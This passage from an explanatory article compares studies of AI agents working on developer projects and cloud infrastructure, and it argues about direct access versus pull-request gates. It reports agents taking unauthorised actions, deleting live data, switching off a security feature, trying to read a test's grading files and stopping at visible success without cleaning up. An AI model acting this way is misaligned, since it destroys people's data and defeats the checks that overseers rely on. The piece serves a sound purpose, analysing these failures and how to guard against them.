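Qu and colleagues' results suggest that the coding tool can matter more than the model. Without the tools' approval gates, Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source tool that tends to pause for confirmation before continuing. The pauses didn't seem to reduce task completion, which was 74.8% in OpenHands and 69.9% in Claude Code, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

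Qu and colleagues' tasks mostly involve files and passwords in a developer's project, and reading a sensitive file without authorisation counts as overstepping. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of the runs the automatic judge had flagged were false alarms, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

Gao and colleagues tested stronger models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, and gave them root access to real and virtual machines. Of the 27 flagged commands, 22 were attempts to look at the test's own grading files. Of the other five, three were destructive file operations, such as deleting live data from a database node, and two switched off a security feature.

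The audit's count of five commands out of 16,511 can't support a general risk rate, because a model picked out the suspicious commands, the researchers kept records only of positive findings, and they had logs for 515 of the 648 attempts. Their analysis of failures also found damage from a command that looks harmless. In 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one attempt opened a damaged SQLite database before copying its log of recent changes, which can destroy the information needed to repair the database. A filter for destructive commands would be unlikely to block opening a file.

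Kaya and colleagues' results varied as much by model as by database. The four main models, all small enough to run on a laptop, permanently lost records in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials. A larger model, tested on some of the tasks, lost records about as often, so size alone may not fix the problem. However, a company would probably use a much stronger model than any of these.

None of these four tests used a live account with a major cloud provider. They measure how often agents attempt or cause damage in a test system, but not how often permissions and policies in a company's real account would have stopped it.

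### The dispute over direct access

Supporters of direct access first cite speed, which is also why engineers bypass their own pipelines. During an outage, an agent could restart a failed server within seconds of finding the fault.

They also point to live feedback, since an agent with direct access can try a fix, see whether it worked and try again. Some of Gao and colleagues' tasks, such as recovering a database node that has stopped responding, can't be done by editing a Terraform file.

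An agent can get most of the feedback with read-only credentials, by watching the logs and checking whether a server has recovered, while a person or the pipeline makes the change. An agent's speed also leaves people less time to step in, as the nine seconds at PocketOS showed.

Agents can also misread the feedback. In Gao and colleagues' tests, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the service worked again but only 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. The clean-up checks came from only two tasks, so that figure could be very different on other tasks. Still, the researchers often saw agents stop as soon as a visible sign of success appeared.

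The main argument for limiting agents to pull requests is that every change then goes through the pipeline's policy checks and leaves a record of who approved it. The agent also needs no production credentials, so it can't misuse them. Ji and colleagues found that agents are worst at identifying a vaguely described target, and a plan lets someone check the target before anything happens.

Their opponents reply that reviewers get tired. If developers approve 93% of prompts in a coding tool, they may approve an agent's pull requests just as readily, especially if it opens 30 a day. Atlassian's reviewers approved a script without checking the list of sites it would delete. A strict rule may also fail in an emergency. If the pipeline is down, someone will probably let the agent use their own session, which is the least protected of the four set-ups.

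Reviewer fatigue is a good reason not to rely on review alone, but it doesn't affect the automated gate, which runs the same rules on the thirtieth plan as on the first. The point about emergencies is stronger. A company can prepare for them by giving the agent a narrow role that is active only during an incident and permits a few easily reversed actions, such as restarting a server or adding capacity.

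Ji and colleagues similarly consider full autonomy reasonable when a task changes one contained object, but want a person involved in changes to deployment, traffic and capacity. Their advice conflicts with letting an agent add capacity on its own, and the high overstepping rates they report on such tasks support it. A fixed limit on how much the agent can add would reduce the risk, but wouldn't help if the agent changed the wrong service.

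The two sides are easier to reconcile if a company decides separately for each action, comparing the harm from waiting with the harm from a mistake. A company may lose orders every minute a server is down, and restarting the wrong server usually does limited harm. Waiting to delete an unused database wastes a little money each day, but deleting the wrong one can close a business for the weekend. The developer who wanted staging cleaned up could have waited until the next morning for someone to read the plan.
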